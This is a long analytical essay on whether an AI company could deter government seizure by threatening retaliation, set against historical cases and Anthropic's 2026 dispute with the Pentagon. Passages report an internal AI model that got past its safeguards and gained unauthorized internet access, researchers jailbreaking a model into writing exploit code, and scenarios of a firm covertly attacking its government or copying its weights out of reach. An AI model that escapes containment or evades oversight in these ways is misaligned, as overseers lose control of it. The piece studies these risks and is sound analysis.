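The European Council on Foreign Relations warned early on, in *When the chips are down*, that the intervention might bring about the result it was meant to prevent. The warning was partly right. The Dutch kept the European factories and the disputed intellectual property but lost the Chinese factories, and Nexperia's Chinese arm is building its own supply chain, as Li (2026) describes in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*.

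China could retaliate because the Dongguan plant lay outside Dutch jurisdiction and a powerful government was willing to use it. An American AI firm might gain similar leverage by putting data centers, staff and copies of its models in a friendly country, but the firm would need that country to risk a fight with Washington on its behalf.

### SpaceX, June 2025

On June 5, 2025, Elon Musk and President Trump quarreled in public over Trump's tax and spending bill, which Musk had been attacking for days. Trump suggested that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Presumably he wanted to punish or quiet Musk; he was not trying to take over any of Musk's companies.

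Musk replied on X that his rocket company, SpaceX, would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American craft then carrying astronauts to and from the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative, Starliner, had performed so badly on its first crewed flight that NASA brought its two astronauts home on a Dragon. Without Dragon, NASA would have depended on Russia to fly its astronauts to the station.

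Musk had no state behind him, but the government could not replace his product. He also controlled SpaceX's votes, so its board could not have stopped him. He still withdrew his threat to retire Dragon within hours, after a stranger on X advised him to cool off for a few days. By retiring it, SpaceX would have lost billions of dollars in contracts and probably its standing with every other government customer.

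Trump didn't cancel the contracts either. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed them and concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to end. If so, the government's dependence protected SpaceX, and would have done so even if Musk had said nothing. The threat may even have hurt him, since the Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials responded to it by urging SpaceX's competitors to develop their own rockets and spacecraft faster.

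### Culiacán, 2019 and 2023

On October 17, 2019, a few dozen Mexican soldiers and police surrounded a house in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa. They had come to arrest Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the imprisoned drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, whom the United States wanted Mexico to extradite.

Hundreds of gunmen from the Sinaloa cartel took over much of the city. They blocked roads with burning vehicles, captured soldiers, helped about fifty prisoners escape and attacked the housing where soldiers' families lived. At least eight people died. Within hours the government ordered its men to release Guzmán. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said capturing one criminal could not be worth more than people's lives, and his security minister admitted the operation had been hasty and badly planned.

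The cartel had far more armed men in the city that afternoon than the state did, though no foreign government supported it. It was already carrying out its threat, so it was clearly not bluffing. In the last section's terms, p was close to 1 and q, the state's chance of disabling the retaliation, was close to zero. The value of holding one prisoner, V, was small by comparison.

The army tried again on January 5, 2023. According to the defense minister, it had watched Guzmán for six months. It captured him before dawn in a village outside the city and flew him to Mexico City. Gunmen blocked the roads again and shot at aircraft at Culiacán's airport, and the government said ten soldiers and nineteen suspected gunmen died. But once Guzmán was in the capital, more violence in Culiacán could not free him. Mexico extradited him that September, and in 2025 he pleaded guilty to drug charges in Chicago.

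The army finished the arrest before the cartel could bargain over it, though the retaliation was no milder. In Schelling's terms, the arrest was brute force, which takes something directly, rather than coercion, which uses threats to make someone give it up. Government agents who had already copied an AI lab's weights would be in a similar position, because the lab's threats would come too late to prevent the copying.

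### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the state wanted | Retaliation | Who stood behind the target | Immediate result | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil, 1951–54 | Ownership of the oil industry | Staff withdrawal and boycott | Britain, then also the United States | Iran held out until the 1953 coup | Company returned with a 40 percent share; Iran took over operations in 1973 |
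| PDVSA, 2002–03 | Control of the managers | Shutdown and alleged sabotage | Business groups and unions, no state | Government won in about two months | About 18,000 staff gone; output never fully recovered |
| Nexperia, 2025–26 | To keep technology and production in Europe | Chinese export ban | China | Minister suspended his order after seven weeks | Court kept control from Wingtech; company split |
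| SpaceX, 2025 | To punish or quiet Musk | Threat to retire Dragon | No state | Musk withdrew within hours | Contracts continued; officials looked for alternatives |
| Culiacán, 2019–23 | The arrest of one man | Armed occupation of a city | No state, but hundreds of gunmen | Government released him within hours | Army captured him three years later |

In these cases, retaliation worked when another state backed it, as with Anglo-Iranian and Nexperia, or when it caught the government unprepared, as in Culiacán. Musk and the PDVSA managers had neither advantage and got nothing. The gains also tended to shrink with time. Guzmán stayed free for three more years, and China got the order against Nexperia suspended but did not get the company.

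Five cases are weak evidence for this pattern. Anglo-Iranian, Nexperia and Culiacán count here as successes and the other two as failures. If the three successes had been spread at random among the five cases, there would be a one in ten chance that they would fall on exactly the three with a foreign backer or a surprised government. The strike arguably caught Chávez unprepared too, since he had to import gasoline. If so, four cases meet the condition, and the chance that three random successes would all fall among them is four in ten.

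Chávez's case also suggests that the size of the demand matters. The strikers wanted him to leave office, so he had almost nothing to lose by enduring the strike. Mossadegh would have had to give up the policy that had made him prime minister. The governments that yielded gave up much less. Mexico released one suspect whom it could arrest again, and Karremans suspended an order when a court was already doing much of what the order was meant to do.

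By this measure, officials could easily drop a plan for a minority stake in an AI firm. If they thought the country's survival depended on controlling the firm, their position would be closer to Chávez's.

### When armed groups fight to change policy

In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), which covers Colombia, Mexico and Brazil, the political scientist Benjamin Lessing argues that drug cartels use violence to constrain states they have no hope of defeating or replacing. Unlike a rebel army, which wants to govern, a cartel wants the government to stay in place but leave it alone. An AI firm resisting seizure would want the same thing, though it has much more to lose than a cartel.

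Lessing distinguishes two ways of using violence for this purpose. In violent lobbying, a cartel attacks the public or prominent people to make leaders change a law. In violent corruption, it threatens police and judges so that they accept a bribe and don't enforce the law. Culiacán is somewhere between the two, because the gunmen forced national leaders to abandon one arrest but didn't try to change the law.

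Pablo Escobar's campaign against extradition, the best-known success of violent lobbying, doesn't fit the pattern in the table. Escobar led Colombia's Medellín cartel and spent years trying to stop the government from extraditing traffickers to the United States. His men murdered politicians and judges, kidnapped journalists and bombed an airliner, killing more than a hundred people. In June 1991 an assembly writing a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians, and Escobar surrendered the same day and was held in a comfortable prison built to his wishes. No foreign state had backed him, and after years of attacks the government can hardly have been surprised.

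Escobar had advantages besides violence. He bribed people, and many Colombians disliked extradition, so politicians could give it up without seeming to surrender something the public valued. His victory was also temporary. He escaped from the prison in 1992, police killed him in December 1993, and Colombia restored extradition in 1997.

When traffickers use violence to change a law, every trafficker benefits, including those who took no risks. This is one reason to expect violent lobbying to be rarer than violent corruption, which benefits the group that carries it out. A lab that frightened the government out of nationalizing AI would also protect its competitors. A threat that protects only one firm, such as a warning against raiding its offices, avoids this problem but makes it easy for the government to single that firm out.

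Lessing's main finding is that a state can reduce cartel attacks by reserving its harshest measures for groups that use violence, since a cartel can then protect itself by avoiding confrontation. If the state attacks a cartel equally hard whether it fights or not, the cartel has little reason to avoid violence. Mexico's crackdown after 2006 made little distinction between cartels, and attacks on the state rose. In Rio de Janeiro, from 2008, police announced which neighborhoods they would occupy and used less force where gangs did not resist. Clashes fell for several years, until the program broke down.

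Similarly, a government could provoke an AI lab to retaliate by making seizure look inevitable, because a lab that expects to lose everything whatever it does has less to lose by fighting. A credible promise to leave cooperative labs alone would give them a reason to cooperate, and the government could make it without help from the courts or the army. The comparison is loose, because cartels already operate outside the law and their members expect violence. Going from lawsuits to sabotage would be a far bigger step for a chief executive than going from smuggling to murder was for Escobar.

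### Why governments refuse bargains

*Building Reputation* (2006), by the political scientist Barbara Walter, used separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 to test whether governments refuse concessions for fear of encouraging other challengers. A government was less likely to make concessions when its country contained more ethnic groups that might make similar demands later, and when the land those groups might claim was more valuable. This helps explain why states fight long wars over regions that seem too minor to justify them, since they are also trying to discourage later claims on other regions.

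Walter's argument holds even when the first concession is small. Suppose a government would lose 50 units more by resisting a firm's threat than by giving in. If ten other companies are watching, and giving in would raise each one's chance of making a threat that loses the government 40 by 20 percentage points, expected future losses rise by 80, so the government should resist. With only two companies watching, they rise by 16, and it should give in. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning makes it easier to understand why Costa Rica refused to pay a ransom smaller than a day's losses.

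The United States has several frontier AI firms, and its government also depends on cloud providers, weapons makers, banks and satellite operators. A president who visibly gave way to one lab would have to wonder whether any of these companies would try threats too. Such a president might fear a repeat of what happened in Venezuela. Chávez reinstated the PDVSA executives in April 2002, and eight months later the company's managers were helping to lead a much larger shutdown. He didn't compromise a second time. The Sinaloa gunmen likewise used the same tactics in 2023 that had worked in 2019.

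Walter's evidence may not fully apply to a firm, because separatists want to take territory away for good, while a firm would be asking the government not to take something new. Conceding to one group also may not encourage others. Erika Forsberg, in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (2013), found little sign that granting territory to one separatist group led others to take up arms. But a government that wrongly believes concessions encourage others will still refuse, so its belief matters more to the firm than whether the belief is true.

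A firm could reduce the problem by making its threat privately. If nobody else knows about the threat, the government can give in without teaching other companies that threats work. But the firm and every official who heard the threat would have to keep it secret, and the firm's competitors would notice that the government had suddenly lost interest in it.

### How far five cases can be trusted

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, so they make retaliation look more successful than it usually is. Culiacán got worldwide coverage because the government let its prisoner go, while a cartel that shot at an arrest party and lost its leader anyway would get a short news story. The cases also differ in almost every respect. Only Iran took ownership of a private company. PDVSA already belonged to the state, and SpaceX faced the loss of contracts. Only the INTESA case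 involved computers, and the sabotage there may never have happened.

The historical record can also err in the other direction, by understating how often threats work. Governments tend to avoid confronting opponents who could hurt them badly, so the recorded confrontations are mostly those in which the government thought it could bear the retaliation. When a threat works perfectly, officials drop the idea before anyone outside hears of it. The number of such cases could be zero or very large.

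Officials' decisions not to act occasionally become public. Karremans told parliament that he could also have used emergency powers or nationalized Nexperia, but decided against both because he "could already see the newspaper headlines", according to DutchNews.nl. The officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts also decided not to act, because they were worried about rockets that the government needed. The public record doesn't show that a threat from the company made the difference in either case.

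## Would making the threat turn the firm into a hostile actor?

A threat may convince officials that they can't leave the firm independent. This is the reaction counted as H in the earlier formula. An influential 2026 essay argued that this reaction would be extreme. That same year, the US government called an American AI company a hostile party, although the company had made no threat.

### Ben Thompson's argument

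Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business. His essay "Anthropic and Alignment" appeared in early March 2026, days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Dario Amodei had publicly compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson asked what would follow if he was right. Gruber (2026) quotes the core of the argument, which has five steps:

1. Power, not law, settles disputes between states.
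2. A few capabilities are strong enough to limit what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. To the extent that AI matches nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have an incentive to destroy it.
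5. So either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

The first step is weaker inside a country than between countries, because an AI firm in California can take its government to court, as Anthropic did when it won one of its two cases.

North Korea is safe because it already has the bomb, and a firm with comparable power would likewise be hard to destroy. The government therefore has the strongest incentive to act while the firm is still approaching that power. Thompson wrote that current models obviously don't rival the military yet, which would put today's leading firms in that period or just before it.

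A threat matters most to the fourth step. The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's two limits on the use of its product by buying from someone else, but changing suppliers wouldn't protect a government from a threat to its payment systems. Officials might therefore reach Thompson's conclusion about a firm that made such a threat, even if the firm's models were much weaker than a nuclear weapon.

Thompson presents this as a description of how states behave, not an endorsement, but some readers didn't accept that. Gruber reports that the journalist Nilay Patel called the passage "a full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations. A chief executive deciding whether to make a threat needs to know only whether Thompson's description is accurate.

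### Noah Smith's version

Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, starts from the state's monopoly on force in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state can't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia could defeat it, so states limit which weapons people may own. Americans may own guns but not tanks with working main guns. They also may not own a nuclear bomb, because its owner could destroy a city before the army could stop him.

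Smith expects frontier AI to become at least that dangerous. Its owners would then be the real rulers, and no state, democratic or otherwise, would let them keep it. He thinks AI companies will have to choose between overthrowing the state and submitting to it, and he recommends submitting.

By Smith's reasoning, the firm's capability is enough to bring on a seizure, whatever the firm says. A threat would still make the seizure happen sooner, because officials currently disagree about whether AI is a weapon, and many of them would conclude that it is once a company had threatened to use it as one.

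Submitting to government control can be fairly mild. A private contractor assembles American nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas, while the government owns the plant and the warheads. An AI firm might dislike a similar arrangement, but its staff would keep their jobs and nobody would have to destroy anything.

### Replies from Rob Wiblin and Dean Ball

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has long argued for more government oversight of AI. In a March episode, he accepted that Thompson may be right about how powerful actors tend to behave, but objected that Thompson's essay slips from predicting that a government will crush a company to treating this as acceptable (Wiblin, 2026).

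Wiblin also doubted that Thompson had identified the government's motive. If officials had just concluded that AI firms were building private nuclear weapons, they would presumably regulate all of them, send Congress a bill, guard against leaks to China and try to keep researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company and gave its rivals looser contracts. Officials came closer to the behavior he expected in June, when they restricted access to Fable 5.

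Wiblin's reply is a good answer to why the Pentagon punished Anthropic. It is less useful to a firm that makes a real threat, because the threat would provide the motive he couldn't find.

The firm would also lose public support by making the threat. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans backed AI companies that restrict military use of their tools as said the military should use those tools however it wants. A company that threatened to cut off people's benefits could hardly expect the same sympathy.

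Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI action plan, thought the government had a point. In passages Smith quotes, he wrote that Anthropic's limits felt more like policy than technical constraints and that the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. But he thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and publicly explain why. In his view, by threatening the company with a label meant for firms controlled by foreign adversaries, the Pentagon had told every investor to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

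If Ball is right, a government that ruins one AI company harms itself, because others later hesitate to work with the government. That harm would be much smaller if the company had threatened to attack federal networks, since few investors would see themselves in the company's position.

### Leverage without a threat

Ball made a different observation in May, quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. He said there are two ways to make Trump back down, flatter him or win, and that the administration avoids fighting people "who we think can land a good punch back at us". The article suggests that the administration was backing off because of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws.

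The timing is consistent with this. On February 27, Trump posted about Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials before announcing its Mythos project on April 7, and gave government partners access. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump's post, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

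Anthropic had not said what would happen if the government kept treating it badly. Officials could see for themselves what they would lose, and they could change course without seeming to give in. If Amodei had stated the consequences, the same meeting would have looked like a surrender by the government, and Walter's work on reputation suggests that governments will accept large losses to avoid that.

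Mythos gave Anthropic the leverage to get a working relationship with the government on one product, but it didn't end the dispute. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", and the government kept defending its case against the company in court. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he said the company was "definitely" still a risk.

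Ball's remark is also one commentator's impression of one president, and a "punch" could mean a lawsuit. Lawfare, while urging Anthropic not to capitulate, noted that this administration often backs down when its targets fight in court.

### How Anthropic became a "hostile party"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret clearance. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

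On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Anthropic made no threats in return.

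Amodei publicly refused the contract term on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Hegseth also said that it wanted "veto power" over operations and that troops would never be "held hostage". This amounted to an accusation of extortion, though Anthropic had only declined the term and explained why.

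Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page justification on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

He had little evidence of hostility, and much of it was Anthropic's statements to the press. He also wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had said at a meeting that the Pentagon could call in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Finally, he wrote that the company's leaders had questioned how Claude was used in an operation. This referred to an executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

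On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or other manipulation of a product by "any person". Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

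Officials who were still hoping for a deal called the company hostile because of some press statements, a telephone arrangement and a question. They might have been exaggerating, but if they said this about a company that refused a contract term, they would readily say it about one that threatened sabotage.

### The two rulings

Because the two laws send challenges to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice.

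In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and misread the statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach a deployed model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

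Supporters of the Pentagon thought she had overlooked the main issue. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets its AI during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports.

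On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage". It also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

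Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. In her view, Congress meant to protect government systems from dangers such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

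Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, since the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of that date, the court had not announced a decision.

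### What a real threat would have changed

Anthropic won in California largely because nobody could show that it might sabotage anything. If Amodei had told Hegseth that Claude would stop working unless the Pentagon backed down, section 3252 would probably have fitted the company well. It would also have been harder for Lin to find that the government should have given Anthropic notice. Lin saw no urgency that excused the government from hearing the company first, but officials who had just been threatened could have argued that a warning would give Anthropic time to carry out the threat. The First Amendment protects a company's criticism of the government, but not extortion.

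Anthropic had a lot to lose by making a threat, even though the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that a firm can lose without threatening anyone. Its position was unlike that of cartels in a state that attacks them all equally hard, which gives none of them a reason to avoid violence. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But it kept selling to most of them, worked with federal agencies on Mythos, and in November listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company under criminal investigation for threatening the Treasury could not have done that.

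Anthropic would also have had fewer allies if it had threatened retaliation. Wiblin notes that OpenAI and Microsoft supported its lawsuit. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials backed its request for a rehearing. It is very unlikely that any of them would have signed a brief for a company that had threatened to disrupt federal networks.

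The threat would most change what the government had to do to protect itself. Officials who distrust a product can stop buying it, as the Pentagon did. A designation pushes the company away, which is close to the opposite of seizing it. But canceling contracts wouldn't protect the government from a company's cyberattacks. Officials would have to arrest people or take control of the computers, so a firm that made the threat to avoid a seizure could leave them with few alternatives to seizing it.

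One dispute can't show how a government would treat a firm that made a real threat. Trump and Hegseth disliked Anthropic's politics, and another administration might have quietly canceled the contract. The courts also disagree about why the government acted. If Lin is right, the public argument turned a contract dispute into a punishment, and a firm that kept its threat private might get a calmer response. If Katsas is right, the refusal was enough to make the government act, and keeping quiet would have made no difference. The Pentagon also didn't try to take over Anthropic, although Hegseth had raised the possibility of compelling it.

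### The crimes involved

Federal prosecutors could choose from several charges, some of which would apply as soon as the chief executive made the threat by telephone.

| Stage | Offense | What it covers | Maximum prison term, first offense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Computer extortion | Threatening to damage computers in order to extort money or another thing of value | 5 years |
| Threat | Conspiracy to impede officers | Two or more people planning to use threats to stop federal officials from doing their duties | 6 years |
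| Threat | Extortion under the Hobbs Act | Obtaining property through threats or fear | 20 years |
| Execution | Computer damage | Deliberately damaging computers | 10 years, or life if someone dies |
| Execution | Destroying property to prevent seizure | Destroying, moving or transferring what agents may lawfully take | 5 years |
| Execution | Destroying records | Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation | 20 years |
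| Execution | Sabotage of defense material | Damaging material for the national defense with intent to obstruct it | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

Extortion is the obvious charge, but the Hobbs Act may not cover the threat. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), a man had threatened to expose a state lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended an investment. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because a recommendation isn't property that one person can obtain from another. The firm's lawyers could make a similar argument, since a firm that demands to be left alone is trying to keep its own property. The computer extortion offense is broader because it covers any "thing of value", though a court would have to decide whether being left alone counts.

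Conspiracy to impede officers seems to be the charge that fits best. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the firm wanted property, only that at least two people had agreed to use threats to keep officials from doing their work. A chief executive would almost certainly have discussed the threat with somebody before making it.

A sabotage charge depends on intent. In 2012 three peace activists broke into a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and sprayed slogans on a building that stores uranium. An appeals court overturned their sabotage convictions in 2015 because they had not meant to interfere with the country's ability to wage war. An engineer who erased a model to stop officials from misusing it could try the same defense, though it would be much weaker if the engineer knew the military was relying on the model.

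If the firm carried out its threat, prosecutors could also ask for harsher sentences under the federal definition of terrorism. The definition covers listed crimes, including serious computer damage and defense sabotage, when the purpose is to influence the government by coercion or "to retaliate against government conduct". Those purposes closely match deterrence by punishment. If the definition applies, the sentencing guidelines start at about seventeen and a half years, unless the maximum for the crime is lower.

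Threats to sue, resign, criticize or stop selling remain legal, with one relevant exception. A company that willfully refuses to fill a priority order under the Defense Production Act commits a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. A threat to withhold a model could therefore become unlawful once such an order arrives.

Executives would be unlikely to overlook these laws, because their lawyers would explain them, and many would resign rather than help plan the call.

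### A company that attacks in secret

A firm that accepted all this might conclude that it should attack without warning. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician, describe such an attack in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. In their scenario, a company covertly attacks its own government, which responds with military force.

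Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid. The scenario is a story, so it gives no basis for estimating how likely such an attack is. The company in it would be using what Schelling called brute force rather than deterrence.

The scenario shows a problem with the open threat. The official who takes the call on Friday can't tell whether the firm is warning him about something it might do or distracting him from something it has already started. If he thinks a distraction is at all likely, he has a reason to treat the call as the beginning of an attack and to ask for soldiers as well as agents.

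## Could the state stop the retaliation by acting first?

The official in the invented case has until Monday to decide, but if he takes the warning seriously, he can send agents on Friday night to disable whatever the chief executive has prepared. Strategists call this pre-emption, which means striking first to remove an opponent's ability to carry out a threat. In the earlier formula, q is the chance that pre-emption works. With q at 0.6, a threat to do damage worth three times the prize failed to deter alarmed officials.

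The American government would almost certainly end up in control of the firm, because the firm has no armed forces of its own (AI-controlled weapons could one day change that). It is harder to say whether the government would get control before the retaliation did its damage.

### What the firm depends on

To retaliate, a firm needs people, computers, electricity and a network connection. Anthropic is the easiest firm to check, because it had to describe its business before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a San Francisco address and states that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of shareholder votes. If a judge found probable cause, agents could arrest those seven in one night, along with the engineers who hold the passwords.

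Anthropic's models run on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data-center clusters, under a contract that either side can cancel (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). An official who wanted to stop the models might need to call only half a dozen companies. Several of them sell competing models, and most have government business to protect.

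*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to set up its own data centers. The company would then no longer depend on a landlord, but it would still depend on a power company. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's arrangement with Google alone at more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and too large a load to hide. Backup generators might keep a building running for a day or two. On June 18 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Those orders concern access and costs, not disconnection.

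The state can prevent retaliation by cutting the firm's network connection only if the firm's AI agents are still inside the network. In September an internal OpenAI model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). The model got out even though OpenAI was trying to contain it, and a firm planning to retaliate wouldn't try to contain its agents.

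A freeze on Anthropic's bank accounts would stop it paying staff within weeks, whereas a customer boycott would take many months to stop the company. Customers can leave at any time while the computing bills stay fixed (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), but Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That would pay its computing bills for about seven years at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026, or about 15 months once its five largest contracts are running in full, at an estimated $103 billion a year.

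Controlling the supply of new chips would work even more slowly. It could ruin a firm over several years, but it wouldn't affect anything the firm planned to do in the next few days.

### Why the firm can't move out of reach

A firm that expected to be seized might try to leave the country first. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that a firm can't escape American leverage by moving its headquarters, because it would still depend on American cloud companies. The firm would also have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and the president could block most of that without asking Congress.

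The first tool is export control. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. The second is the power to freeze assets and transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That power would apply even to a firm that left its chips behind, since any move abroad requires dealings with foreigners. People who break either set of rules can go to prison.

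The firm couldn't do it quietly either. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier firm would need to move millions. Banks, shippers, cloud providers and advisers that helped would be breaking the law themselves, so the firm would be acting almost alone.

Redwood also considers a firm that abandons its American assets and starts again with whoever will follow. Individuals could probably leave with their own money. But the US government could press chipmakers not to supply the new company, and every bank that wants to do business in the United States would avoid it. If the company took its models illegally, it would arouse suspicion by having a highly capable system without the long training runs needed to make one. Redwood thinks these drawbacks would deter most attempts, unless the firm was already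 far ahead of its competitors.

Redwood concludes that firms can't use the prospect of leaving as a bargaining chip. It also expects that stopping a firm from leaving would be much easier for the government than nationalizing it, because the legal routes to control are limited.

The argument is convincing about relocation, but retaliating requires far less than relocating. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, contains 2.8 trillion learned numbers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, these take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. A firm could therefore copy its main product without the visibility that makes moving a company so hard.

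### How the government got Fable 5 switched off

In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to selected organizations defending their networks. After the release, Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

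According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (relayed in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone within hours, although the order didn't require it to cut off Americans.

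In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disagreed with the order but said it was complying. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested this and reported that even its small, older Haiku model could reproduce the demonstration.

Rozenshtein explains that the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a license, without the usual public rulemaking. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He found the authority plausible, but it wasn't clear that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server is receiving an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to such remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't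 cover it.

On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to major new models, staff to help with testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research.

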